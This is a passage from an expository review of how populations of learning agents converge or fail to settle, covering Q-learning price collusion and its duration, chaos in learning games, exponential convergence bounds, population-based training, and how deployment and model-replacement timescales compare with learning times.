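For a length of 50, a forward chance of 0.3 and a backward chance of 0.2, the first term is 50/0.1 = 500. In the second term, 0.2/0.01 = 20 and (2/3)⁵⁰ is almost zero, so the term is about −20. The total is about 480 deviations. Swapping the two chances makes the first term −500 and the second 30 × (1.5⁵⁰ − 1), or about 19 billion.

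| Steps to the competitive state | Forward 0.3, backward 0.2 | Both 0.25 | Forward 0.2, backward 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 480 | 5,100 | 19 billion |
| 100 | 980 | 20,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

When forward steps are more likely than backward ones, the wait grows roughly in proportion to the distance. When backward steps are more likely, the firms need an improbable run of forward steps, and the wait grows exponentially with the distance, as it does for a population that escapes a convention through errors.

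The formula gives the number of deviations, which are on average 1/ε periods apart. With ε at 0.001, 480 deviations take 480,000 periods and 19 billion take 19 trillion. Xu and Zhao used an exploration rate of 10⁻¹⁰ in their pricing simulations, which they had to accelerate to complete. A rate of 10⁻⁵ gave nearly the same number of deviations. This scaling fails when exploration is frequent, because the firms then often deviate together or before they have settled after the last deviation.

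The lengths and chances in the table are only illustrations. Nobody can observe the real values directly, so Xu and Zhao estimated them from simulated markets with 100 prices. The fitted formula predicted convergence times well for settings they had not used to fit it.

To explain those times, they split the learning rate α into two parts. The part α(1 − γ) controls how quickly a firm learns from the profits it earns, and a smaller value means a longer walk. The part αγ controls how strongly exploration inflates estimates, and a larger value makes backward steps more likely when both firms explore at random. With a learning rate of 0.15, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the first part from 0.075 to 0.015 and raises the second from 0.075 to 0.135. Patient firms therefore face a longer walk in which backward steps are more likely, and their convergence time grows faster than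 exponentially with the discount factor.

Slower learning has opposing effects because it lengthens the walk but weakens the inflation. At a discount factor of 0.75, lowering the learning rate first lengthened the wait, then shortened it sharply, then lengthened it again. An operator who slowed an algorithm's learning to make the market more predictable could not easily tell whether the wait would become longer or shorter.

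In auctions, differences in how fast bidders converge can easily look like differences in the final outcome. Earlier simulations had found that Q-learners bid competitively when the winner pays the second-highest bid but keep bids low when the winner pays its own. Xu and Zhao show that both formats have the same competitive end state in their model. As they gradually changed the price from the second-highest bid to the winner's own bid, the number of deviations needed to reach that state rose from one to over 10,000, even when bidders explored only their best responses. It rose much faster when bidders could also explore unprofitable bids.

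### Models that make cooperation look permanent

Some analyses suggest that memoryless cooperation need not end at all. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, considered a game in which an agent can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. They found that ε-greedy learners without memory have a cooperative resting point whenever

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

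If the benefit is four times the cost, this condition holds for any exploration rate below 50%. The agents converge to this point if their initial estimates are high enough, and they cooperate more at lower exploration rates. This point is not an equilibrium of the game, because each agent would still gain by defecting. Geng and colleagues call it a *pseudo-equilibrium* and attribute it to insufficient exploration.

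At this point the agents' estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal. If both start to defect, both earn little, so their estimates for defecting fall and both return to cooperating. This works as long as they switch actions at the same time. Models of this kind average out randomness, so two agents that start identical stay identical.

Xu and Zhao argue that the actual algorithm breaks this symmetry. Each agent learns from its own random experiences, and eventually one defects while the other is still cooperating. The defector then gets a high payoff, and the agents can fall into mutual defection, which is hard to leave. Xu and Zhao also tested a similar averaged model by Banchio and Mantegazza, which predicts more cooperation when agents explore less. When they reduced the exploration rate from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵ and lengthened the runs to match, cooperation became less common across a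 wide range of payoffs. In some settings, agents reached mutual defection even though the payoff from defecting was only 7% higher than from cooperating.

Averaging can therefore hide a transient or make it look permanent. The models that Goll and colleagues criticise did not show a transient of millions of steps because they left out how rarely agents update some estimates. A model that leaves out chance differences between agents can produce the second error.

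### Learners that remember past prices

The case for lasting collusion is stronger when learners can respond to the previous round. They can learn *win-stay, lose-shift*, a strategy in which an agent cooperates after both agents made the same choice and defects after they made different ones. If one agent defects, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

In the game of Geng and colleagues, an agent that defects once against this strategy saves the cost *c* immediately but loses a round of mutual cooperation, worth *b* − *c*, one step later. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

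γ > c/(b − c).

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, any discount factor above one half is enough to sustain this cooperation. It is a true equilibrium, and it survives occasional errors because the punishment ends. The harsher "grim trigger" strategy, which defects forever after a single defection, becomes unstable when agents are very patient and explore little.

Learners may not find an equilibrium even if they could sustain it. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn add that the strategy's basin of attraction must be large enough for learners to end up there. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, learners that began by always defecting left that state and learned win-stay, lose-shift. For learners with memory, competition may therefore be a transient phase before longer-lasting collusion.

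That change happens by chance, because the agents learn from small samples of experience. In a related game with two equilibria, Geng and colleagues show that moves between them become exponentially rarer as agents collect more experience before each update. Larger batches reduce the noise that helps agents leave an equilibrium, so they would prolong this kind of transient. However, they remove the one that Goll and colleagues describe, because agents correct neglected estimates sooner.

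The work above leaves open whether collusion survives if exploration never stops. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a one-period memory and a constant exploration rate. Under these conditions the agents keep moving between cooperation and defection, so the relevant measure is the share of time they spend cooperating.

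Meylahn and Schäfer reason that an agent is most likely to abandon a strategy in the situation where its estimates for the two actions are closest. They therefore compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under constant defection. Let R be the reward when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. Cooperation has the larger gap, and should take up more of the agents' time, when

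γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε) · (2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S))).

With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the discount factor must exceed 0.54. If R falls to 0.7, the threshold rises to 0.85. The rule relies on a rough argument, but it performed well across 13,680 combinations of settings. Its macro F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was between 0.85 and 0.95. A perfect score is 1, and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

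Each simulation ran for 200 million periods. For some combinations of learning and exploration rates, this was shorter than the mixing time, and the share of time spent cooperating still depended on where the agents started. Such agents might cooperate for most of an endless run yet defect throughout any run short enough to observe, or the reverse. Meylahn and Schäfer left most of these combinations out of their main test, so its accuracy applies mainly to agents that learn and explore fairly quickly.

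### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues called this *genuine* collusion and contrasted it with *spurious* collusion, in which prices are high because the algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The distinction matters for policy because a firm with a better algorithm could profit from breaking up spurious collusion but would gain little from trying to break up genuine collusion.

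Critics argue that simulations can produce spurious collusion. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, Abada and Lambin identify fading exploration as a main cause of high prices and suggest that apparent punishments may be by-products of learning. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that learners that don't explore can get stuck at any shared price, but that learners reach the competitive price if they update their estimates for every price in each period, including prices they did not charge. Genuine collusion could not explain these high prices, because the firms have no memory and the high prices disappear when they learn more from the same experience.

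Genuine collusion isn't always permanent, however, and spurious collusion isn't always temporary. How long each lasts depends on whether the algorithms keep exploring:

| | Exploration fades out | Exploration continues |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious collusion | Can last for ever | Ends in the games that Xu and Zhao study, but the wait can be extremely long |
| Genuine collusion | Can last for ever | Ends and returns, and may take up most of the time |

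An observer can tell genuine from spurious collusion by checking, as Calvano and colleagues did, whether either firm could have earned more by undercutting. Their results are good evidence that simple learners can reach genuine collusion, but they let exploration fade, so the results don't show whether collusion would survive continued exploration. Meylahn and Schäfer show that cooperation can survive it in a game with two actions, where each agent has 16 possible strategies. The same result may not hold in a market with 15 prices, where each firm has more than 10²⁶⁴ possible strategies. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms consistently charge more than the competitive price.

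### When the transient does the harm

With Xu and Zhao's memoryless firms, the harm occurs during the transient, when buyers overpay until prices fall to the competitive level. Their total loss depends on both how high prices are and how long they take to fall. A proof that prices will eventually fall is therefore of little use to buyers if it takes 19 billion deviations.

Spurious collusion harms buyers while it lasts, so a sudden breakdown helps them, unlike the breakdown of a good convention. Anything that keeps prices steady prolongs the harm. More exploration doesn't always help, because random trials of very low prices can restore the inflated estimates that cause firms to abandon price wars.

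The entry of a new competitor can bring prices down. An entrant starts untrained and explores widely, while an established firm may have stopped exploring. Without exploration, the established firm no longer pushes its estimates back up, and each price war lowers them further. In simulations by Lambin that Xu and Zhao discuss, prices fell to the competitive level under these conditions. This effect depends on the established firm not resuming exploration when the entrant arrives.

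Firms have little reason to choose learning rules that end the harmful phase early. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) proves that when two players each choose how their algorithm explores, every equilibrium of that choice is collusive. If this result carries over to real markets, the firms that profit from the transient will partly determine how long it lasts.

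## The case that learning populations may never settle

Agents that keep learning from one another may never settle, and may instead cycle or behave chaotically for as long as they learn, as the two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma eventually did. Calling such a pattern a transient may be wrong, because the word implies that something more lasting will follow. On this view, convergence is a special case, and an operator who waits for a stable regime before judging a population may wait for ever. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of simple learners, in which researchers can vary the game, the agents' memory and the size of the group.

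### An endless chase in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two agents that learn to play rock-paper-scissors against each other. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1. A tie earns the first agent ε₁ points and the second ε₂, where both numbers lie between −1 and 1. If the first agent plays action i with probability xᵢ, that probability changes at the rate

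dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (payoff of action i − the agent's average payoff),

and the second agent's probabilities yᵢ follow the same rule. This is the *replicator equation*, which biologists use for natural selection. Here it describes agents that adjust in very small steps, never forget and don't explore.

If the first agent plays rock a little too often, the second earns more with paper and shifts towards it. Scissors then becomes better for the first agent, and once it shifts, rock becomes better for the second. The only equilibrium is for both agents to play each action a third of the time, and it isn't obvious that they will ever settle there.

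If the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one agent's gain is always the other's loss, they can't. Sato and colleagues show that the equations then conserve a quantity, which amounts to the product of all six probabilities:

x₁ · x₂ · x₃ · y₁ · y₂ · y₃.

This product is highest at the equilibrium, where it equals (1/3)⁶, or about 0.0014. Agents that start anywhere else have a lower product that stays constant, so they never approach the equilibrium. The system has no attractors and therefore no final regime.

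When ties are worth 0 points, the agents' strategies change in a regular pattern. When a tie is worth 0.5 points to one agent and −0.5 to the other, some starting points still lead to regular patterns, but others very close to them lead to chaos. In the fastest chaotic run that Sato and colleagues report, small differences grew by about 6% per unit of time. At that rate, two runs that began one part in a million apart would differ by 10% after about 190 units.

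If the game isn't zero-sum, the agents can approach a cycle in which they play almost pure rock, then paper, then scissors, staying with each for longer and longer. The three competing species described earlier follow a similar cycle. When ties bring the two agents a net gain, the time they stay with each move also becomes irregular.

The agents in the zero-sum game fail to settle, yet their average payoff over time is exactly what they would earn at the equilibrium, although their payoffs vary more from step to step. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this case with agents that share common resources and learn in steps of constant size. It finds that chaos leaves these agents worse off than they would be at the equilibrium, because they persistently miscoordinate even though their interests are closely aligned.

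### How common chaos is in random games

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) tested whether rock-paper-scissors is an unusual game by generating two-player games with 50 actions per player and random payoffs. Each agent keeps a score for every action. At each step, it multiplies each score by 1 − α, so that old experience fades, and adds what the action would have earned against the other agent's current strategy. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β · score).

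The outcome depends on how quickly the agents forget and on how their payoffs are related. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to larger groups and found the same broad pattern:

| Relation between the agents' payoffs | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | One fixed point | Mostly chaos |
| Unrelated | One fixed point | Often cycles, near the boundary between stable and unstable learning |
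| Aligned | One fixed point | Several fixed points; the start decides which |

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because any amount of forgetting makes the agents converge. The last row fits the naming game, which has several possible conventions.

Galla and Farmer found that payoffs in chaotic populations alternated between bursts of large fluctuations and quiet periods, so these populations don't always look chaotic. In their most irregular example, the probability of a given action could be as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then briefly become high.

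If the other agent's strategy stayed constant, an action's score would approach its payoff divided by α. The agent would then choose actions with probabilities proportional to e^(payoff · β/α), which is the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of

T = α/β.

In this model, forgetting faster therefore has the same effect as exploring more.

For unrelated payoffs and a large number of actions, Sanders and colleagues calculate that *p* players settle on a single fixed point only if

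T > √(e · (p − 1)),

where *e* is 2.718 and T is measured against the typical difference in payoff between actions. Their solution also gives the agents' behaviour at this boundary. An agent there plays an action whose payoff is one standard deviation above average e^(1/√(p − 1)) times as often as an average action. That is 2.7 times as often with two players, 1.6 times with five and only 1.1 times with 101. In a large group with unrelated interests, the agents settle only if they barely respond to what their actions earn.

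This calculation assumes very large games, which makes it hard to check. The simulations had at most five players, and the five-player games allowed only four actions each. With so few actions, the agents settled at somewhat lower values of T than the theory predicts. Random payoffs are also a poor model of many deployments, where agents share tasks and goals.

Permanent chaos is hard to tell from a long transient. Sanders and colleagues ran each simulation for up to 500,000 steps and classed it as chaotic if it had not settled by then. They also saw runs that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point, particularly when the agents had long memories and weakly aligned payoffs. Some of the runs they counted as chaotic might therefore have settled if they had run longer. Sanders and colleagues consider such cases uncommon, and the boundary they calculated doesn't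 depend on these runs, because it marks where the fixed point becomes unstable.

Galla and Farmer suggest that people may learn near or inside the chaotic region, based on values of α and β that experimenters have fitted to human play, though most of those experiments used small games. The comparison is even weaker for language-model agents, which don't choose actions by adding up scores. If the comparison holds at all, an agent with constant weights and a memory of five interactions forgets quickly and should be relatively stable. An agent with a growing archive, or a model that developers keep retraining on its interactions with other models, would be more likely to cycle permanently.

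### Enough exploration guarantees convergence

The main reply to this view is a theorem. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that a continuous-time version of Q-learning reaches a unique equilibrium in any game if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ · (N − 1).

Here N is the number of agents, and δ is the most that one agent can change another's reward for a given action by switching its own action. The learning equation is the one Sanders and colleagues used, with T in place of α/β. The agents reach a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each follows the Boltzmann rule given what the others do. This equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium only as T falls towards zero.

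The condition T > δ(N − 1) is demanding because it makes agents respond only weakly to one another, which is why they converge. Together, the other agents can change the reward for any action by at most δ(N − 1). When T is larger than that, an agent's odds of choosing one action over another can vary by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, whatever the others do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector's reward falls from 5 to 1 if the other agent stops cooperating, so δ is 4 and the theorem requires T to be above 4. At T = 4, both agents would cooperate about 41% of the time, and each could gain roughly 0.6 points a round by always defecting. The theorem doesn't apply to the oscillating agents of Goll and colleagues, because they explored far less, with T at 1, and corrected only the estimates for the actions they took.

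Many games need less exploration than the theorem requires. If every pair of agents plays a zero-sum game, any positive T is enough, and this includes the chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors. The proof by Hussain and colleagues implies that the agents' distance from the equilibrium (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Tt). With T at 0.01, it halves within 69 units of time. With T at 0.0001, halving could take up to 6,900 units. A tiny amount of exploration therefore makes agents that would never have settled do so after a long transient, but someone who watches for much less than 1/T units might not notice the difference.

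Sanders and colleagues found chaos in zero-sum games with three or more players, even when the players forgot some of their experience. The results are compatible because payoffs in those games depend on the combination of everyone's actions, and the games can't be divided into zero-sum contests between pairs.

#### Fewer neighbours, less exploration

The dependence on N is bad news for large populations, but it assumes that every agent affects every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replaced N − 1 with the number of neighbours that an agent has in a network. They also derived a second condition for games that consist of separate interactions between neighbours:

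T > ½ · σ · (largest number of neighbours),

where σ measures how far those interactions are from being zero-sum.

They tested it on a variant of the Shapley game, a three-action game in which some learning rules are known not to converge. In this game σ is 2. If 15 agents all interact with one another, each has 14 neighbours and T must exceed 14. On a ring each agent has two neighbours, so any T above 2 is enough, however large the ring is. In simulations, the exploration agents needed grew linearly with the size of a fully connected group and stayed flat on a ring. Restricting who interacts with whom may therefore be a more practical way to stabilise a large population than making every agent behave more randomly.

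#### What the exploration costs

Exploration usually lowers the agents' payoffs. In the 2023 paper, Hussain and colleagues generated 35 random games in which five or seven players each had five actions. As T rose, the average total payoff fell, though not in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, raising T from 1 to 4 increases each agent's payoff from about 1.6 to 2.1 points a round, because agents that explore more also cooperate more.

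They also prove that, under certain conditions, agents that never settle earn at least as much in total as they would at the equilibrium. The conditions are that payoffs come from pairwise interactions, that the agents' average strategies approach the equilibrium, and that in the long run the agents do no worse than the best constant strategy. An operator who cared only about total payoff might prefer to let the population cycle. But an agent can lose consistently without this showing in the total, and a cycling population is harder to audit.

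The 2024 paper proposes a compromise. The agents begin with enough exploration to converge. A central controller then repeatedly lowers the exploration rate of whichever agent has the most to gain by changing its strategy, and stops when the population no longer settles. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this method generally brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. The controller tests for convergence using only the last 500 iterations, so a long quiet phase, like that of the cooperating Q-learners, could pass the test without being stable.

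### Convergence that takes exponentially long

Some populations are certain to converge but may need so many rounds that the guarantee has little practical value. One example is *fictitious play*, a learning rule from 1949. In each round, an agent counts how often the other has played each action and chooses the best response to those frequencies.

Fictitious play always converges in *potential games*, which include all games where the agents receive identical payoffs. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed a game of this kind in which convergence is extremely slow. With four actions per agent, the shared payoffs are as follows:

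| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent picks the row and the other the column. The only equilibrium is the cell worth 7. If they start at the cell worth 1, they visit every non-zero cell in order of value:

| Rounds | Payoff to each agent | Length of the phase |
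|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4–10 | 3 | 7 |
| 11–37 | 4 | 27 |
| 38–173 | 5 | 136 |
| 174–989 | 6 | 816 |
| 990 onwards | 7 | Permanent |

The last delay begins at round 174, when column 2 would have earned 815 points against all the rows played so far and column 3 would have earned nothing. From then on, column 3 is better by only one point a round, so it needs 815 rounds to catch up. Each phase lengthens the record of past play that the next change must outweigh.

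By the same arithmetic, the agents need about 4.6 million rounds with six actions and 106 billion with eight. With n actions, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ · ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴. Panageas and colleagues prove this for any way of breaking ties, whereas an earlier exponential bound for zero-sum games relied on ties being broken in the least helpful way. The average number of rounds over random starting points also grows faster than exponentially.

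The game is artificial, and the delay depends on agents weighting their entire history equally. An agent that forgot 1% of its record each round would leave the cell worth 6 in fewer than 200 rounds. Still, the example shows that long memory can make temporary phases look stable even when agents have identical interests. Each phase lasts several times as long as the one before and ends without any outside change.

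#### A limit on every learning rule

No learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game if each agent initially knows only its own payoffs. Hart and Mansour (2007) show this in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* by counting the bits that agents must exchange, including what they reveal through their actions, before reaching equilibrium.

Their simplest proof divides n agents with two actions each into two teams. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of actions, and each team has a secret list of some of them. Everyone in a team gets a high payoff when the current combination is on its list. Otherwise, two of its members play a game in which one of them always wants to switch. The agents can therefore all be content to keep their actions only at a combination on both lists. In the worst case, the teams must exchange 2ⁿ bits to find out whether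 such a combination exists.

For 20 agents, this is about a million bits. If the agents communicate only through their actions, they exchange at most 20 bits a round and need over 50,000 rounds. Fifty agents need more than 20 trillion rounds. Exponential bounds also hold for equilibria in which agents randomise, and for games where any sequence of self-interested improvements always ends at an equilibrium.

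Language-model agents can send much more than one bit at a time. A million bits is about 130 kilobytes, which a group could exchange in a few long messages. But 50 agents would need around 140 terabytes, and longer messages don't reduce that total. The bound therefore matters for large groups if their payoffs are as complicated as the secret lists. If everyone's interests can be described briefly, the agents can share that description instead.

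These bounds are consistent with the convergence theorem for Q-learning, because agents that explore heavily can settle far from a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mansour also find that agents can reach a *correlated equilibrium* with an amount of communication that grows only polynomially with the number of agents. In a correlated equilibrium, agents act on signals, as drivers do at traffic lights, and no agent gains by ignoring its own signal. Designers who want a population to settle quickly could therefore provide shared signals.

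### Training populations that move in phases

In *population-based training*, many reinforcement learners train against one another, and the set of opponents changes as they learn. Two experiments from the 2010s show how long one phase can last before another replaces it.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an area with movable objects. They received no reward for using the objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters with them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over obstacles. After only 10 million more, the hiders began locking the ramps in place at the edge of the area. In all, as many as six strategies appeared, each creating pressure for the next.

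Someone who stopped training at 90 million episodes could have concluded that shelters were the final outcome. The timing also depended on the scale of training, so even a researcher who knew the whole sequence couldn't have applied the episode counts to a different set-up.

In the second experiment, agents harvested apples from a shared stock that could regrow only if some apples remained. According to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), a single agent learned to harvest sustainably, but a group went through three phases. As the agents got better at finding apples, they began to strip the stock. At worst, they ate everything by about step 500 of a 1,100-step episode. After roughly 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover.

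The agents recovered by excluding one another. They could tag a rival with a beam, which removed it from the game for 25 steps. As they learned to do this, some took over territories and harvested sustainably within them. The collapse was therefore a transient that ended without outside help, but in the regime that followed, inequality rose on maps that allowed such exclusion.

#### Progress and going in circles

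Agents that keep producing new strategies for a long time may be improving or going in circles. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues separated the two by splitting a competitive game into a *transitive* part, in which better agents beat worse ones, and a *cyclic* part, which works like rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose that strategy B beats A by 4 points, C beats B by 4, and A beats C by 1. Each strategy's average score against all three, counting a draw against itself, is −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. These ratings are the transitive part. Based on these ratings alone, B should beat A by 1, C should beat B by 1, and C should beat A by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by 3 points.

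If strategy B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, an agent that trains only against the latest opponent will move from A to B to C and back to A. It wins every time it switches, so its recent results look like steady progress. A *league* avoids this by keeping copies of old opponents, so a new agent must also do well against strategies that current players have abandoned. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft II, trained in such a league.

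Training against the whole history of opponents is a form of fictitious play, which makes the average strategy converge in two-player zero-sum games. In the example, the league would approach a mixture of about 44% A, 44% C and 11% B, which no strategy can beat. The newest agent may still keep switching among the three, so the population may be settled if judged by the whole league but not if judged by its latest member. The league also changes more slowly as it grows, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of it.

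## How learning time compares with deployment time

The longer a population stays in use, the more its final regime matters compared with its transient. Simulations measure time in steps, and a step can last a second or a day. Faster computers don't always shorten a step. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a pricing algorithm can't learn from a price until customers have reacted to it, and that German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour.

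| Process | Steps | One step an hour | One step a minute | One step a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus in the naming game (three of four models) | 15 | 15 hours | 15 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Pricing with a newer algorithm (Frick) | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 35 days | 14 hours |
| Pricing with Q-learning, mid-range exploration | 850,000 | 97 years | 1.6 years | 10 days |
| One million steps, for comparison | 1,000,000 | 114 years | 1.9 years | 12 days |
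| Two Q-learners cooperating before the collapse | 2,000,000 | 228 years | 3.8 years | 23 days |
| Memoryless firms with an unfavourable walk | 19 trillion | 2.2 billion years | 36 million years | 600,000 years |

If two cooperating Q-learners took one step a second, their cooperation would collapse within a month. It would last longer than any firm that used them if they took only one step an hour. The same algorithm can therefore stay in a transient for its whole deployment in a slow market but leave it quickly in a fast one.

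Groups of language-model agents can settle within days even at a slow pace. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents with memories and assigned personalities contact one another freely on three simulated social platforms. In each of ten runs from the same start, broad early contact shrank to a few lasting pairs within 65 hours. But a pair that had been in contact for seven hours in a row had about an 81% chance of continuing for another hour, which implies only about five more hours on average. The network as a whole therefore looked steady even though its members kept changing partners.

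### A faster way to learn collusion

Calvano and colleagues suspected that more advanced algorithms would learn to collude faster than theirs. Frick tested this in the same simulated market, with two firms using *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement learning method based on neural networks.

Q-learning is slow partly because each experience updates only one of the 3,375 values in a firm's table. Updating each value 20 times would take 67,500 periods even if the firm always chose prices at random. But a firm can't learn to collude while its rival chooses at random, because such a rival doesn't punish price cuts. So both firms must spend much of their time using what they have learned, which raises the total to around a million periods.

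Soft actor-critic replaces the table with two networks. The critic estimates the value of any price in any situation, and the actor turns the last prices into a probability distribution from which the firm draws its next price. When the critic learns that a price is profitable, its estimates for similar prices change too, whereas a Q-learner treats neighbouring prices as unrelated. In every period the networks train on 128 past experiences drawn at random from a store of up to 100,000, so the firm can learn from the same experience many times.

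The firm also explores more selectively. The actor tries to maximise the average of

q(s, a) − α · log σ(a | s),

where q is the critic's estimate for price *a* in situation *s*, σ is the probability density that the actor gives to that price, and α sets how much randomness is worth. The second term rewards unpredictability, so the firm experiments most where several prices look about equally good. If the actor could produce any distribution at all, the best one would follow the Boltzmann rule with temperature α.

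Frick's firms maximise average profit instead of discounted profit, so their patience doesn't depend on how long a period lasts. With Calvano's discount factor of 0.95 and hourly periods, a firm would value a profit one week away at less than 0.02% of the same profit now, and few real firms are that impatient.

In 100 sessions, prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 periods, profits were on average about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Profits for Calvano's slower learners reached 70% to 90% of the way.

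Frick also tested whether learned punishments made price cuts unprofitable. For each firm in each session, Frick stopped the learning, let both firms settle for 50 periods, and then had the firm charge, for one period, the price that would earn it the most against its rival's last price. In 36% of these tests, the firm's average profit over the next 100 periods was no higher than it would have been without the deviation. Frick reports this as 36% of simulations, but the figure counts individual tests.

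This percentage is weak evidence that the firms had learned to punish. It was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and firms had little to gain by deviating. It then fell to 29% before rising again. The rivals' responses are better evidence. In the cases that passed the test, the rival cut its price after the deviation, and then both firms gradually raised their prices. In the other cases, the gains were typically hundredths of a percent, but these are averages over 100 periods. A firm that earned 5% more in one period and escaped punishment would show a gain of just 0.05%.

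The collusion may not be permanent either. Frick notes that firms that have learned to punish undercutting tend not to forget it until identical experiences fill their memory. Filling a memory of 100,000 experiences takes at least 100,000 periods, or about 11 years at one period an hour. After that, the firms may forget that undercutting is unprofitable.

High prices without punishment can arrive much sooner. Frick's firms got more than 80% of the way to monopoly profits in about 5,000 periods when they used another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. That is about seven months if prices are set hourly. This collusion was spurious, since the firms charged high prices whatever their rivals did.

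### Higher margins at German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied real prices at German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no published list of the stations that used it, so the researchers looked for stations where several pricing habits, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they reacted to rivals, changed abruptly at about the same time. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

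Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins by about 15% overall. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted it, compared with markets where none did. Frick puts this increase at almost a third, so its exact size is uncertain. Stations in fully adopting markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise, a pattern that resembles punishment for undercutting.

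In an earlier version of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins did not start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. Frick says the whole process took a couple of years. Hourly pricing would produce about 17,500 prices in two years, which is a third of the number Frick's algorithms needed and less than 2% of a million.

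One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated firms began with random prices, while algorithms like the stations' first train on historical prices, sales and costs, as Clark and Ershov explain. Competing stations may also have used the same software supplier. If a supplier pooled data from 100 stations, it would get 100 observations an hour instead of one.

The software may not have learned by trial and error. A supplier could have programmed it to match price cuts, or given it a model of demand for estimating what untried prices would earn. A demand model would explain fast learning but not necessarily high margins, because simulated learners with that kind of information reached the competitive price in the work of Asker and colleagues. Without knowing which algorithms the stations ran, nobody can say how much of the year's delay was due to learning. Some owners may also have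 been slow to trust the software, although suppliers say that most customers let it run on its own.

The petrol station data are good evidence that buyers can pay more within two years of stations adopting pricing algorithms, however long simulated algorithms take to converge. They are weak evidence about the long run because, in the 2021 version of the study, they end in December 2018, about 18 months after most stations adopted the algorithms, and cover only the first months of higher margins.

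### Replacing agents before they settle

Most AI models stay current for far less than 5.7 years. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Five months contain about 3,650 hourly steps, or 7% of Frick's 50,000. If every new version started from scratch, a population that needed 50,000 steps to settle would never settle.

Inheritance changes this only if it is nearly complete. Suppose a population is due for replacement every five months and passes on a share *f* of its accumulated experience each time. Just before each replacement, that experience approaches

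5 / (1 − f) months.

If each version of an agent passes on half of its accumulated experience to the next, the total reaches at most ten months, however many versions follow. To reach the 68 months that 50,000 hourly steps require, each version would have to pass on about 93%.

Resets have a different effect on changes that happen by chance, such as escapes from a convention through errors. If the wait is memoryless, a reset to the old convention doesn't postpone the escape, but a reset after the escape undoes it. With an average wait τ and a reset every R, the population spends a share

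1 − (τ/R) · (1 − e^(−R/τ))

of its time in the new regime, assuming it doesn't leave by itself. For an average wait of five years and a reset every five months, that is only 4%. If the new regime survived replacement, the population would eventually spend all its time there.

#### What the new agents inherit

A convention could outlast every agent that created it, even if no agent deliberately passes it on. If an operator replaces all 24 agents in the naming game at once and gives the new ones empty memories, the convention disappears. If the operator replaces them one at a time instead, the convention probably survives, because each newcomer meets only agents that use the established name. Llama agents nearly always switched names after a first failure, so a newcomer would soon conform.

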